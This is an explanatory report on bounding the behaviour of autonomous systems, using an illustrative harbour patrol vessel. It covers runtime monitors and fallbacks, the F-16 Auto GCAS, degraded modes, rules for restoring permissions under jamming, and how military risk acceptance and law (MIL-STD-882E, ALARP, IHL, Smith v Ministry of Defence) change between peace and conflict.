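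Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, gives another reason to keep the check separate. In a June 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy, he argues that an adversary who can manipulate an AI model's inputs can often manipulate its safeguards too. He therefore wants a mechanism outside the model to decide whether an action may go ahead, and to block it if authorization does not arrive in time.

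The standards body ASTM International covers this kind of design for aircraft in F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (current edition 2021). The standard was written with uncrewed aircraft in mind, so a team with a boat would have to adapt it. It adds an input manager, which checks sensor data before the monitor and fallback use them.

Nagarajan and colleagues, who worked on the standard, described two of its main ideas before the final text appeared. The monitor, switch and fallback must meet the same level of assurance that the complex function would have needed on its own. Wherever the complex function operates, a monitor must be able to detect misbehaviour and a fallback must be able to keep the system safe. If either is missing, the team must build it or forbid operation there. The harbour vessel's fallback is to stop, which is unsafe in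 the ferry lane, so the vessel may not patrol the lane unaided until the team adds a fallback that steers it clear.

### Why the switch must come early

A monitor that intervened only when the vessel reached the boundary would be too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. Braking can no longer prevent a crash, even though the car has not hit anything yet. They therefore define a state as safe only if the fallback can keep the machine within its limits from then on, which makes many states unsafe even though they break no limit.

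For the harbour vessel, a safe state is one from which it can still stop short of the boundary. The team can reuse the formula for the margin in its written limits. Once a second, the monitor works out where the planner's next command would take the vessel and how fast it would then be going. It allows the command only if, one second later:

```
distance to boundary ≥ v × t + v² ÷ (2 × a) + e
```

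As before, v is the speed, the delay t is 2 seconds, the braking rate a is 0.5 metres per second squared and the position error e is 15 metres (all values are illustrative).

Suppose the vessel is 150 metres from the boundary and heading straight for it at 10 metres a second. If the planner commands it to hold that speed, the vessel will be 140 metres away a second later and need 135 metres, so the monitor allows the command. If the planner commands it to accelerate at 0.5 metres per second squared, the vessel will be just under 140 metres away but need 146, so the monitor rejects the command and the fallback brakes. If the monitor instead waited until the vessel was 80 metres away to trigger the fallback, the vessel would cross the boundary at about 6 metres a second, even with a perfect position reading.

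This formula is enough for a straight boundary in still water. Near a moving ferry, the monitor can instead simulate the fallback manoeuvre and check that the vessel would stay clear of the ferry throughout. Hobbs and colleagues explain that a safe region is hard to calculate in advance for a complex system, while a simulation adapts more easily to changing surroundings but becomes less accurate the further ahead it runs.

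A monitor that checks one command at a time can miss a bad sequence. According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), earlier work on these monitors focuses on immediate safety, such as avoiding collisions, rather than on whether a command leaves the rest of the mission feasible. The harbour vessel could pass every one-second check and still block the harbour mouth. The team therefore needs a second monitor that checks the vessel's positions over the past few minutes.

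### Automatic ground-collision avoidance in the F-16

The F-16 fighter has a system of this kind in service, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), in which the human pilot takes the place of the complex controller. Hobbs and colleagues describe a flight over Arizona in May 2016, when a student pilot passed out during a turn at nearly 9 g. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds while his instructor radioed him to recover. At the instructor's third call, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up, recovering it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

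The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now, and compares it with a digital terrain map. It starts the recovery when that path comes too close to the ground. The F-16 always uses the same manoeuvre, a roll to wings level and a 5 g pull. Engineers can verify a single fixed manoeuvre in advance, and pilots recognise it from their training.

The designers of Auto GCAS put doing no harm first, not interfering with the pilot second, and preventing collisions third. The system therefore stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, and when a subsystem that supports it has failed. The pilot can interrupt a recovery or switch the system off. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order of priorities was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn it off.

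The designers needed to know how late a recovery had to start to avoid annoying an alert pilot. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up at the limit of their comfort. From these flights, the designers concluded that a recovery would not be a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. Pilots can select smaller safety buffers for low flying, but these give less protection.

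These priorities suit an aircraft whose pilot is nearly always right. On a harbour vessel with nobody aboard, an unnecessary stop usually does much less harm than hitting a swimmer. The team could therefore reasonably give collision avoidance a higher priority and accept more false alarms.

The published counts of lives saved differ slightly. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, an undated page by the aircraft's maker, credits the system with 12 saves involving 13 pilots. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, also undated, reports 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. According to the laboratory, pilots flying working aircraft into the ground account for 75 per cent of F-16 deaths, and Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of such crashes. The saves are good evidence that the design works in service, but they do not establish the 98 per cent figure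 because they leave out the crashes that the system failed to prevent.

The US Navy will begin installing the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on its Super Hornet and Growler jets, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

On 6 January 2026, a Taiwanese F-16V disappeared on a night mission after its pilot reported a mission computer fault, according to FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears*. The aircraft did not have the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS), which is difficult to fit to Taiwan's older F-16s because their flight controls are analogue. But a former F-16 instructor quoted in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) warned against blaming the loss on its absence. Auto GCAS takes data from the same mission computer, so it could not have acted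 if that computer had failed.

### When the monitor loses its position

Auto GCAS also relies on GPS, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology*. The harbour vessel's monitor has a similar weakness, because it can enforce a boundary only with a good estimate of the vessel's position.

If somebody jams satellite navigation, the vessel can estimate its position from its heading and its speed through the water. But these do not reveal how far the tide has carried it. If the tide may run at up to 1 metre a second, the possible error grows by 1 metre every second, and the monitor must widen its margin to match. The table gives illustrative margins, leaving out further drift while the vessel brakes:

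| Time without a satellite position | Margin at 10 m/s | Margin at 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 135 m | 50 m |
| 1 minute | 195 m | 110 m |
| 5 minutes | 435 m | 350 m |
| 10 minutes | 735 m | 650 m |

After 10 minutes at the lower speed, only about a fifth of the basin is left to patrol, and after about 16 minutes none is. The vessel should therefore slow down at once and find its position another way, for example by measuring its distance to the pier head and the breakwater with radar.

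A false position is more dangerous than a missing one, because the monitor keeps working with the wrong data. Hobbs and colleagues point out that with a faulty navigation unit, a recovery system could roll an aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. They suggest checking that each component still sends a regular "heartbeat" signal and that its data are plausible. If the harbour vessel's satellite position jumps 80 metres in a second, the monitor should reject it, because the vessel cannot move that fast. But if an adversary shifts the position by half a metre a second, the false position would pass that check, because the tide could move the vessel at that speed. The monitor needs an independent measurement, such as the radar distances, to detect the slower shift.

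### How a system can tell that it has left its ODD

Instruments can measure position, speed and visibility, so a monitor can usually detect when the vessel has crossed a numerical limit in its operational design domain (ODD). Learned perception is harder to monitor, because no instrument measures whether a scene resembles the ones used in training and trials. An image classifier may give an unfamiliar object a confident label, because its confidence score also comes from its training.

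Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) proposes surrounding learned components with monitors that detect unsafe or unexpected behaviour and switch to a safe alternative. The difficulty lies in recognising what is unexpected. For the harbour vessel's classifier, the team could combine several indirect signs:

- poor light, glare, or spray on the lens;
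- a radar contact where the camera picture contains only open water;
- a label that keeps changing while the boat stays the same;
- failure to recognise a known buoy that the vessel passes on every lap;
- a statistical score for how much the image differs from the training images.

These signs also produce false alarms. For example, if the statistical score wrongly flagged 1 per cent of images and the vessel checked one image a second, it would raise 36 false alarms an hour. Requiring three flagged images in a row would help less than it seems to, because successive pictures of the same wave look alike, so false alarms will often come in runs.

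On a clear day, none of the signs would reliably expose a speedboat that smugglers have draped in fishing nets, because the camera works, the radar detects a boat, and the picture resembles many of the pictures of fishing boats in the training data.

Limiting what a wrong label can cause is therefore safer. In the design that Nagarajan and colleagues describe, the monitor may watch the whole system's behaviour instead of the complex function, so the harbour vessel's monitor can enforce the written rule to avoid every floating object without judging the classifier's labels.

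### Failing safe or continuing in a degraded mode

Once a monitor detects a fault, the simplest response is to stop. Hobbs and colleagues note that ground vehicles and vertical-takeoff aircraft can come to rest somewhere safe. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so it may instead circle in a place known to be clear.

Ending the flight can also be the safest choice. Nagarajan and colleagues describe ALAADy, a German cargo-aircraft project in which a monitor ends the flight if the aircraft leaves its permitted area, to keep it from flying over a populated area. This is acceptable because the aircraft flies over unpopulated land. Ending the flight over a town could kill people on the ground.

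Stopping can be dangerous for the harbour vessel too, if a ferry is coming. Its boundary monitor may then signal it to brake while its collision monitor signals it to move out of the way. According to Hobbs and colleagues, designers can have the system deal with the most urgent danger first, at the risk of crossing a less important boundary, or build an integrated system that computes a manoeuvre satisfying both monitors where possible. The integrated system can find better solutions but costs more and takes longer to build. Simply ranking the dangers may be enough for the harbour vessel. Its software line is well short of the public channel, so it can cross the line by 20 metres to avoid a ferry without entering the channel.

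For most of the vessel's faults, the best answer is a degraded mode that removes some permissions and keeps the rest. These entries are illustrative:

| What fails | What the vessel may still do | What it may no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Radio link | Avoid traffic, record what it detects, return to its berth | Start any action that needs approval |
| Satellite navigation | Patrol slowly near the middle, using radar for its position | Patrol near the boundary |
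| Cameras | Track boats by radar and report their positions | Identify boats or move closer to them |
| Radar | Go slowly to the nearest refuge, using its cameras | Patrol |
| The monitor | Hold position clear of traffic and call the operator | Anything else |

One jammer may block both the radio and satellite navigation. Under the rule in the first row, the vessel would then return to its berth, but under the rule in the second, it would stay near the middle of the basin. The team has to decide in advance which rule applies. Here the vessel should probably stay near the middle until radar gives it a reliable position, and then return to its berth.

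### Restoring permissions

A system also needs a rule for returning control or permissions when a sensor recovers. If it restores them as soon as a reading crosses a threshold, it may switch back and forth repeatedly while the reading hovers there. Hobbs and colleagues warn that this switching, which engineers call chattering, can wear out equipment and interrupt its work. A more serious risk is that the system becomes unstable. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026) cites a 1999 result by Hespanha and Morse that switching too quickly between modes can cause this even if each mode is stable.

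One remedy is hysteresis, which sets a higher standard for regaining control than for keeping it. Another is a latch, which keeps the fallback in control until a separate condition holds. Auto GCAS, for example, continues its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a collision-free course.

In an August 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli proposed a similar rule for autonomous weapons, under which a weapon's permissions "contract immediately, but recover deliberately". He imagines a loitering munition that correctly loses permission to attack when its link drops and its sensor picture degrades. If one clean position update then restores full permission, an adversary can influence when the weapon may attack.

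Before the mission, people specify the evidence that each class of action requires, such as healthy sensors, accurate navigation and a confirmed target identity. If any required item fails, the system immediately loses permission for that class of action. To regain it, the system needs sustained good evidence, confirmation from an independent source, new input from an operator, or some combination of these.

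Oktenli would also tie each restored permission to the evidence that justified it. If the target track, the navigation data or the software version changes before the system acts, the permission lapses. Suppose the harbour operator lets the vessel play a message asking a skiff to turn away, but before it plays, the tracker loses the skiff and picks up another boat nearby. Her approval applied only to the first boat, so the vessel needs new approval from her.

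Pulsed interference shows why the rule for restoring permissions matters. Suppose somebody jams the vessel's satellite navigation for 5 seconds, stops for 5 seconds, and repeats this (illustrative figures). The permission to patrol near the boundary depends on satellite navigation:

```
Seconds             0-5   5-10  10-15  15-20  20-25  25-30
Interference        on    off   on     off    on     off
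Single threshold    no    YES   no     YES    no     YES
30 s of good data   no    no    no     no     no     no
```

With a single threshold, the permission returns every 10 seconds and lasts for 5. Over 10 minutes, it returns 60 times, at moments the adversary chooses. If the rule requires 30 consecutive seconds of good data, the count never exceeds 5 and the permission never returns. A rule that added up all the good seconds would restore the permission after a minute, at the end of the sixth clear interval.

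A timer is not enough by itself. An adversary who learns that it lasts 30 seconds can stop jamming for 35 seconds at a time, and the permission will return for the last 5 seconds of each gap. A longer timer would prevent that but would also keep the vessel restricted for longer after a harmless interruption. Independent confirmation, such as a matching radar position, is harder to defeat by timing the interference.

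Oktenli's rule is a proposal, not a tested standard. He does not suggest one waiting time for every system, because a weapon that defends against a massed attack and a munition near civilians need different rules. His technical report on a recovery program, *Cognitive Authority Recovery Architecture (CARA)* (2026), describes more than 27,000 simulated trials but lists validation with real hardware among the remaining gaps.

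*Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) tested a similar rule for software agents, in which any restriction cancels all progress towards restoring permissions. How the rule handled past observations greatly affected how long it took to withdraw and restore permissions, but changed a measure based on the number of transitions by less than one percentage point. A navy that counted only how often permissions changed could therefore miss a dangerous difference in timing. These results do not show how a boat or weapon would perform under real jamming.

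### Could an adversary jam the system into inactivity?

Oktenli acknowledges that if interference removes permissions, an adversary could jam continuously to make an area safe from the weapon. He replies that keeping full permissions does not defeat jamming and only lets the weapon act on evidence that may be wrong. A system should lose only the permissions whose evidence has failed. A weapon that has lost permission to attack could still navigate, follow a target, relay data or return to a chosen area. A weapon might even keep permission to attack some kinds of target if several independent onboard sensors agreed.

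This reply is convincing for the harbour vessel. If an intruder jams its satellite navigation, the vessel can still track him by radar and report him, and the interference gives the watch room a reason to send the crewed patrol boat. It is weaker for a gun whose only job is to stop incoming missiles. If jamming takes away the gun's permission to fire, it cannot protect the ship, even if it can still track the missile. Forces that expect constant jamming, as in Ukraine, need sensors that do not all fail in the same way. Without such sensors, the commander has to decide before the mission whether firing wrongly or failing to fire would be worse.

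Some permissions should not return automatically. If the harbour vessel loses permission to identify boats because it reported a fishing crew as intruders, 30 seconds of clear pictures do not show that anyone has fixed the classifier. *ARC-2* (2026), a proposal for overseeing AI systems, would restore permissions in stages. A person would first confirm every consequential output. A supervised trial would follow, then an audit of what went wrong and whether the repair worked. The proposal also warns that operators who expect every suspension to be permanent have a reason to hide faults. A harbour operator who thinks she will lose the vessel for good after one report may not mention the fishing crew.

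## Setting the acceptable risk in peacetime and in conflict

Written limits, an alert operator and an onboard monitor make an autonomous system safer, but some risk always remains. For example, the harbour vessel's sensors may miss a swimmer. The risk owner has to decide how small the chance of that must be, and may accept a different level of risk in conflict than in peacetime.

### Severity, probability and the risk matrix

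American defence programmes rate hazards with a standard called MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012). An amended edition of September 2023 is the current one, according to GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), so a team should check the 2012 definitions against it. Like the British ratings in JSP 936, the standard combines severity with likelihood. It has four categories of severity, each of which also covers environmental damage:

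- catastrophic: a death, a permanent total disability, or a loss of at least $10 million;
- critical: a permanent partial disability, injuries that may put at least three people in hospital, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million;
- marginal: an injury that costs somebody at least one working day, or a loss of $100,000 to $1 million;
- negligible: anything less.

The team then estimates how likely the mishap is and reads the risk level from a matrix:

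| Likelihood in the life of one item | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: likely to happen often | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable: will happen several times | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional: likely to happen sometime | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote: unlikely but possible | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable: generally under one in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

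Running down a swimmer could kill him, so the severity is catastrophic. If the harbour team thinks this is unlikely but possible in the vessel's lifetime, the risk is serious. To lower it, the team should first try to design the hazard out, for example by choosing a water jet with no exposed propeller. If that is impossible, it should change the design to reduce the harm, then add devices such as automatic braking, then alarms. Signs, procedures and training, such as telling the operator to look out for kayaks, come last, and the team should avoid relying on them alone for catastrophic and critical hazards.

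Under the standard, a risk is acceptable if the appropriate authority is willing to accept it without further precautions. That authority must accept the risk before people are exposed to it. The Department of Defense names the authorities in a separate instruction, but the standard also requires a representative of the users, equivalent in rank to the official accepting the risk, to formally agree to any serious or high risk.

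A greater risk generally needs a more senior risk owner, as with the approval levels in JSP 936. A senior official can delay a programme or pay for a better sensor, while a harbour commander who is short of crews may feel forced to accept the risk. But the official may not know the classifier well, so the papers sent to the official have to describe its weaknesses plainly.

The matrix is coarse, placing the death of one swimmer in the same column as the sinking of a ferry with 200 passengers. It also covers only mishaps, which the standard defines as events that cause *unintentional* harm. That definition excludes the deaths of a patrol crew under enemy fire, although enemy fire may be the greatest danger the crew faces in wartime.

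### As low as reasonably practicable

British law instead requires people responsible for equipment to reduce safety risks until they are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Under the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Acquisition Safety Policy* (2024), a team normally starts with the precautions that count as good practice for similar equipment in similar use. If it is unclear whether a further precaution is worthwhile, the team compares the reduction in risk with the sacrifice required, and must adopt the precaution unless the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate.

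Suppose a second thermal camera would cost £40,000 a year and prevent 0.01 expected deaths a year. If the ministry's economists value the prevention of one death at £2 million, the benefit is £20,000 a year. The camera costs twice its benefit, which is probably not gross disproportion, so the team should expect to buy it. If the camera cost £2 million a year, or 100 times the benefit, the team could reasonably refuse. (These figures are illustrative, and where the line falls between 2 and 100 is a matter of judgment.)

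A risk that is as low as reasonably practicable may still be too high. The Ministry of Defence requires a separate judgment on whether the remaining risk is tolerable, taking into account what society would accept. If a vessel would still kill a swimmer every summer after the team has tried everything practicable, the team should not run it.

The British duty also continues after a risk is rated low. If a £50 bracket would stop the searchlight from dazzling skippers, the team should fit it, however small the risk.

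In some circumstances, the UK Ministry of Defence can rely on an exemption from a statutory standard that would prevent it from delivering a military capability, but only after officials have considered and rejected every other course. The ministry requires each exemption to have clear approval, a defined period, and a review before it expires.

### Why conflict can change the answer

Part of the change needs no exemption, because the sacrifice in the British test includes time and operational effects as well as money. If fitting the second camera would take the harbour vessel out of service for six months, a crewed boat could cover for it at little risk in peacetime, but in wartime that boat's crew would be under fire throughout, and the sacrifice might be grossly disproportionate.

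A larger change comes from the danger of the alternatives. The following illustrative figures give the expected deaths for each hour of patrol, counting everyone whom the patrol puts at risk:

| | Crewed boat | Autonomous vessel | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | 0.000001 | 0.00001 | Crewed boat, by a factor of 10 |
| Conflict | 0.0004 | 0.0001 | Autonomous vessel, by a factor of 4 |

The crewed boat's figure in conflict is based on four crew members, each with a 0.0001 chance of dying per hour. Over 1,000 hours, expected deaths in peace would be 0.001 for the crewed boat and 0.01 for the autonomous vessel. In conflict, they would be 0.4 and 0.1, respectively.

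The better choice reverses even though the autonomous vessel has become ten times more dangerous. It may now have to work among unlit boats, with its satellite navigation jammed, while families flee in dinghies. But the crewed boat has become 400 times more dangerous, because an enemy is trying to kill the people on it. (The crewed boat could also hit bystanders, but even at ten times its whole peacetime rate that would add only 0.00001.)

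A risk owner who looked only at the matrix could miss this reversal. If the autonomous vessel ran for 10,000 hours in conflict, it would be expected to cause one death, so its risk would be high. The crewed boat could look safer because its rating would not include crew deaths under fire.

Cancelling the patrol is another option. Leaving the basin unpatrolled for one night probably does no harm in peacetime, but in conflict an intruder might use that night to fix explosives to a moored warship. If the expected loss without a patrol were 0.002 deaths an hour, even the crewed boat would be better than no patrol.

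Delay also becomes more dangerous. By the figures above, replacing the crewed boat with the autonomous vessel prevents 0.0003 expected deaths an hour. If the team spends 90 days on further trials while the crewed boat patrols day and night, the delay adds about 0.65 expected deaths (2,160 hours × 0.0003). The trials are justified only if they are likely to prevent more deaths than that later. It might be better to run them while the vessel does the safest part of the job.

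The choice between the vessels depends on the estimates. If the autonomous vessel's true rate in conflict were 0.0005, the crewed boat would be the better choice. In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues want decision-makers to consider the size of the risk, people's appetite for it, and "background knowledge", meaning how robust the information behind the estimate is. A risk owner should see the plausible range as well as the single number, and few teams will have run the vessel long enough for that range to be narrow.

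### Which law applies

The law also changes when an armed conflict begins, but less than people often suppose. Most peacetime law stays in place, and international humanitarian law (IHL) adds rules of its own:

| Body of law | In peacetime | In armed conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights law, here the European Convention | The state may use lethal force only when absolutely necessary for a few purposes, such as protecting someone from unlawful violence | Still applies, though a state can derogate for deaths from lawful acts of war |
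| Workplace safety | Employers must prevent or adequately control risks to people who use work equipment | Still applies unless an exemption or similar exception covers the case |
| Rules at sea | Vessels must keep a proper lookout, travel at a safe speed and avoid collisions | Still govern ordinary traffic, though warships may sail without lights |
| Rules in the air | Civil aircraft follow common rules, and military aircraft must have due regard for their safety | Due regard for civil aircraft remains, and a state may close its airspace |
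| IHL | Mostly does not apply | Forces may attack combatants and military objectives, within limits that protect civilians |

International humanitarian law (IHL) and human rights law differ most on deliberate killing. IHL generally permits a soldier to shoot an enemy combatant who poses no immediate danger, unless the combatant has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight. Human rights law rarely permits a police officer to shoot someone who poses no immediate danger. IHL also permits some attacks that are expected to kill civilians.

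This matters much more for an armed system than for the harbour vessel. If the vessel runs down and kills a swimmer, that is an accident rather than an attack, so nobody can excuse the death by weighing it against a military advantage. The commander must still take care to spare civilians during military operations, and the rules on lookout and speed still apply in most of the harbour.

Human rights law also affects how a state organises its forces. In *Smith v Ministry of Defence*, the UK Supreme Court (2013) held that British soldiers in Iraq were within the United Kingdom's jurisdiction under the European Convention. Lord Mance explained that the right to life requires a state to maintain a framework of rules that protects life and, in some circumstances, to take practical steps when a particular person is in danger. For dangerous activities, the framework must cover licensing, operation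 and supervision. A state that sent autonomous boats among swimmers with no such rules could therefore have a legal problem before anyone was hurt.

### What does not change

IHL's rules on distinguishing targets, excessive civilian harm and precautions bind the forces that carry out an attack, however urgent the mission. Any conditions from the legal review of a weapon also remain in force. A commander who is short of time may accept a higher risk that a weapon will be lost or miss its target, but she may not waive the requirement that it tell a fishing boat from a missile boat.

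Which precautions are feasible depends on the circumstances. With a day to prepare, the commander can check the next day's fishing schedule, but with 20 seconds she cannot. She is still responsible for precautions that people could have taken earlier, such as loading a map of the fishing grounds before the weapon left port.

A declaration of war does not make the system more reliable. If the harbour classifier mislabels one boat in 50 by day, it will do so at least as often on the first day of a conflict, and probably more often once skippers turn off their lights and stop broadcasting their names. Under the American definition, a risk can become acceptable overnight because the authority is now willing to accept it, even though nobody has changed the vessel. The record should therefore keep the estimated risk separate from the decision to accept it. If an official lowers the rating to "medium"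 because the mission matters, the next commander may think the vessel has become safer.

### Combat immunity and *Smith*

The doctrine of combat immunity also protects British forces from some claims for compensation. They owe no duty of care in negligence while actively operating against an enemy, so a person they injure cannot win damages by showing that they were careless. The doctrine does not make an unlawful attack lawful.

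The limits of combat immunity come partly from *Shaw Savill*, a 1940 Australian case about a warship that collided with another ship while both were sailing without lights. One of the judges, Dixon, said nobody could imagine a court deciding whether a sailor fighting on his ship might have been more careful. But he saw no reason to free a warship's officers from their duty of care while the ship was going to its anchorage or manoeuvring among other ships in a harbour. The government was eventually found liable at trial.

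A routine wartime patrol by the harbour vessel looks much like Dixon's harbour example. If the vessel hit a fishing boat, the navy probably could not escape a claim just because the country was at war. The navy would have a better argument if the vessel had been chasing an enemy boat that was attacking the moored warships.

*Smith* concerned decisions made well before any fighting. Some of the claims arose from the 2003 offensive on Basra, when one British tank fired on another. *Case Comment* (Solomou, 2013) reports that the claimants alleged the ministry had failed to provide available technology that would have protected against friendly fire. Other claims concerned soldiers killed by roadside bombs in lightly armoured Land Rovers. The ministry asked the courts to dismiss the negligence claims without a trial.

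The UK Supreme Court refused by a majority. Lord Hope, who wrote the leading judgment, held that combat immunity should be construed narrowly. When officials decide what to fit to a tank or how to train its crew, there is "time to think things through", so it is not unreasonable to expect them to take care. The court allowed the tank claims to go to trial, without finding that the ministry had been negligent. It left a judge to decide, on the evidence, whether one of the Land Rover claims concerned decisions local commanders had taken during active operations. Lord Hope also warned courts not to impose unrealistic or excessively burdensome duties on the people responsible for military decisions.

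Lord Mance disagreed because he thought a court could not separate equipment from events on the ground. In the tank case, the claimants alleged that a major had been told about the other tanks and had them pointed out to him, but passed none of this on. About 12 hours later, the crew under his command mistook those tanks for the enemy. To decide whether better equipment would have prevented the deaths, a court would have to decide whether the major was the real cause. Lord Mance feared that years of such litigation would make commanders and officials defensive.

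His objection would apply strongly to an autonomous system, where a supplier's training data, an engineer's threshold and a commander's order may all contribute to one wrong identification. Lord Hope's reasoning may matter even more. A soldier under fire chooses a target in combat, but when software chooses it, people made much of the decision months earlier, in an office, when they selected the training data and thresholds. That part of the decision probably falls outside combat immunity, although *Smith* was not about autonomous systems and did not settle the point. Forces that automate a task may therefore expose more of their choices to legal claims.

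Claimants also face a six-year limit on civil claims from overseas operations, which a 2021 Act set and courts cannot extend, as Ellis explains in *Access to justice for injured service personnel*. The Prosperity Institute's *Warfare not lawfare* would restrict legal challenges further. It argues that judges erode the forces' effectiveness when they use the European Convention to review decisions taken in the fog of war, and it proposes a bill to stop this. That argument is strongest for split-second decisions and much weaker for a classifier that engineers had a year to test.

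### Who bears the risk?

In the harbour example, the autonomous vessel saves lives in conflict, but it also changes who dies:

| Expected deaths per hour in conflict | Crewed boat | Autonomous vessel |
|---|---|---|
| Crew | 0.0004 | 0 |
| Bystanders | 0.00001 or less | 0.0001 |

Replacing the crewed boat with an autonomous one saves roughly four crew members for every bystander the autonomous boat kills. Total deaths fall by about three-quarters, but the danger to swimmers and fishing crews rises at least tenfold.

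One argument for accepting this is that every life counts equally, so the navy should choose the option with fewer total deaths. The bystanders also gain from a defended harbour. A conscript sailor may have had no more choice about the risk than the fisherman.

The argument against moving risk from sailors to a fishing crew is that sailors have training, armour and a duty to face danger, while the crew has none of these and never agreed to the exchange. If forces may move risk from their own people to bystanders whenever the total falls, they have little reason to minimise the bystanders' share.

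The law may add to this incentive. After *Smith*, a soldier or his family may be able to sue over poor equipment, but a bystander hurt in active operations against the enemy cannot sue in negligence over how the forces fought. He may have other claims. Lord Mance quoted an earlier case in which Lord Brown sceptically imagined a court telling a state to protect its ground troops with airpower even if more civilians died. A duty to protect soldiers, taken alone, could have that effect.

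A simple calculation shows how much depends on the value people put on a bystander's safety. Suppose that a risk owner counts the death of a bystander as w times as bad as the death of a crew member. Leaving out the crewed boat's small risk to bystanders, the autonomous vessel is the better choice only if:

```
w × 0.0001 < 0.0004
         w < 4
```

Someone who sets w at 2 would send the autonomous vessel, while someone who sets it at 5 would send the crew. Engineering can make this disagreement matter less, though it cannot resolve it. If a lower speed limit halves the risk to bystanders, the autonomous vessel is the better choice for any w below 8, so both people would send it.

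Banning every transfer of risk to bystanders would therefore be too strict, because it would leave four sailors under fire to spare a fisherman a one-in-a-billion chance of death. But a commander should take precautions before comparing the risks to sailors and bystanders. A commander who has not slowed the vessel, warned the fishing fleet or closed the basin to swimmers has no good reason to impose the higher risk on fishermen and swimmers.

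Blanchard and colleagues also recognise different risk thresholds for combatants and noncombatants. They would have a forum of stakeholders set the tolerable level of risk for autonomous weapons, but they acknowledge that it is hard to define the community that should decide if a weapon may be used anywhere in the world. A harbour is an easier case, because its ferry company, fishing fleet and residents can all send representatives. If the vessel goes to a foreign port, the people at risk there will usually have no say.

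Counting deaths also leaves out other harm. Blanchard and colleagues cite research on the effects of living under drones in places such as Afghanistan and Pakistan, which found that some children stopped attending school. An autonomous patrol that never hit anyone could still keep people in a fishing village from going out on the water.

### Do strict peacetime rules leave forces unready?

The case for accepting more risk in peacetime is that a force cannot learn to fight if its rules forbid training in the conditions it would face in a conflict. If the harbour vessel may patrol only by day, its operators will not practise at night and nobody will learn how often the classifier is wrong after dark. When a conflict begins, the commander will have to do without night patrols or order them with no evidence of how the vessel performs at night.

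In some circumstances this argument justifies real risk. Suppose that 300 hours of night trials, at 0.00001 expected deaths an hour, would reveal a fault that otherwise adds 0.0001 expected deaths an hour in conflict. The trials cost 0.003 expected deaths. If a conflict would involve 2,000 hours of night patrols, fixing the fault would save 0.2. The trials are then worthwhile if the chance of such a conflict is above 1.5 per cent (0.003 ÷ 0.2). Closing the basin during trials would reduce even that cost. (All these figures are illustrative.)

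But this argument supports more trials, not looser rules on ordinary patrols. Another 300 hours of ordinary patrols among unsuspecting night swimmers, with nobody recording the classifier's mistakes, would carry a similar risk and yield very little information.

The question of acceptable risk is separate from a wider argument among British politicians about defence readiness. According to the House of Lords Library (2026), the strategic defence review of 2025 found that existing laws are too inflexible to let the government respond as threats escalate, before a crisis becomes a war. The review recommended a defence readiness bill with reserve powers to mobilise industry and reservists. The government accepted the recommendation but left the bill out of its legislative programme in May 2026. Lord Robertson, who led the review, called the omission a "major failing".

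These concerns may be well founded, but they are about ports, factories and reservists, so they do not show that safety rules on autonomous systems are too strict. To show that, someone would have to identify a useful trial or exercise that the rules prevented, and explain why a more senior risk owner, a closed range or a temporary exemption could not have allowed it. Even Lord Mance, who wanted to keep courts away from decisions about equipment for war, thought that equipment should at least be safe and training adequate for peacetime activities.

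### Hostile acts short of war

The hardest decisions come when somebody attacks or probes a force outside armed conflict. Suppose three unlit fast boats circle off a harbour mouth at night while someone jams satellite navigation. The boats may belong to smugglers, teenagers or a foreign navy testing the defences. A patrol crew could be in as much danger as in wartime, but peacetime law applies. Bystanders may also be more exposed than in a war, because ferries are still running and nobody has warned swimmers.

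The commander can still compare the two boats. Let p be the probability that the night is as dangerous as a conflict, and otherwise use the peacetime figures:

```
crewed boat        (1 − p) × 0.000001 + p × 0.0004
autonomous vessel  (1 − p) × 0.00001  + p × 0.0001
```

The two are equal when p is about 0.03, so a 3 per cent chance of real danger is enough to make the autonomous vessel the better choice on total deaths. If the death of a bystander counts twice as much as that of a crew member, and all the peacetime deaths are of bystanders, the threshold rises to about 8 per cent. (These are again illustrative figures.)

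A threshold that low could justify sending the autonomous vessel on many nights, but it does not justify relaxing the limits on what the vessel may do to other people. A 3 per cent chance of an attack is a good reason to keep four sailors ashore, but a poor reason to let the vessel block or ram the boats, because there is a 97 per cent chance that there will be no attack.

British forces have a similar problem with drones over their own bases. The UK government's memorandum *Armed Forces Bill 2026* (June 2026) says that defence personnel currently have no authority to act against drones in the UK. Only police forces, prison services and certain other named bodies may interfere with a drone to detect or prevent an offence. The Ministry of Defence Police can obtain authorisation, but they are not permanently at every site, and the number of incidents is rising.

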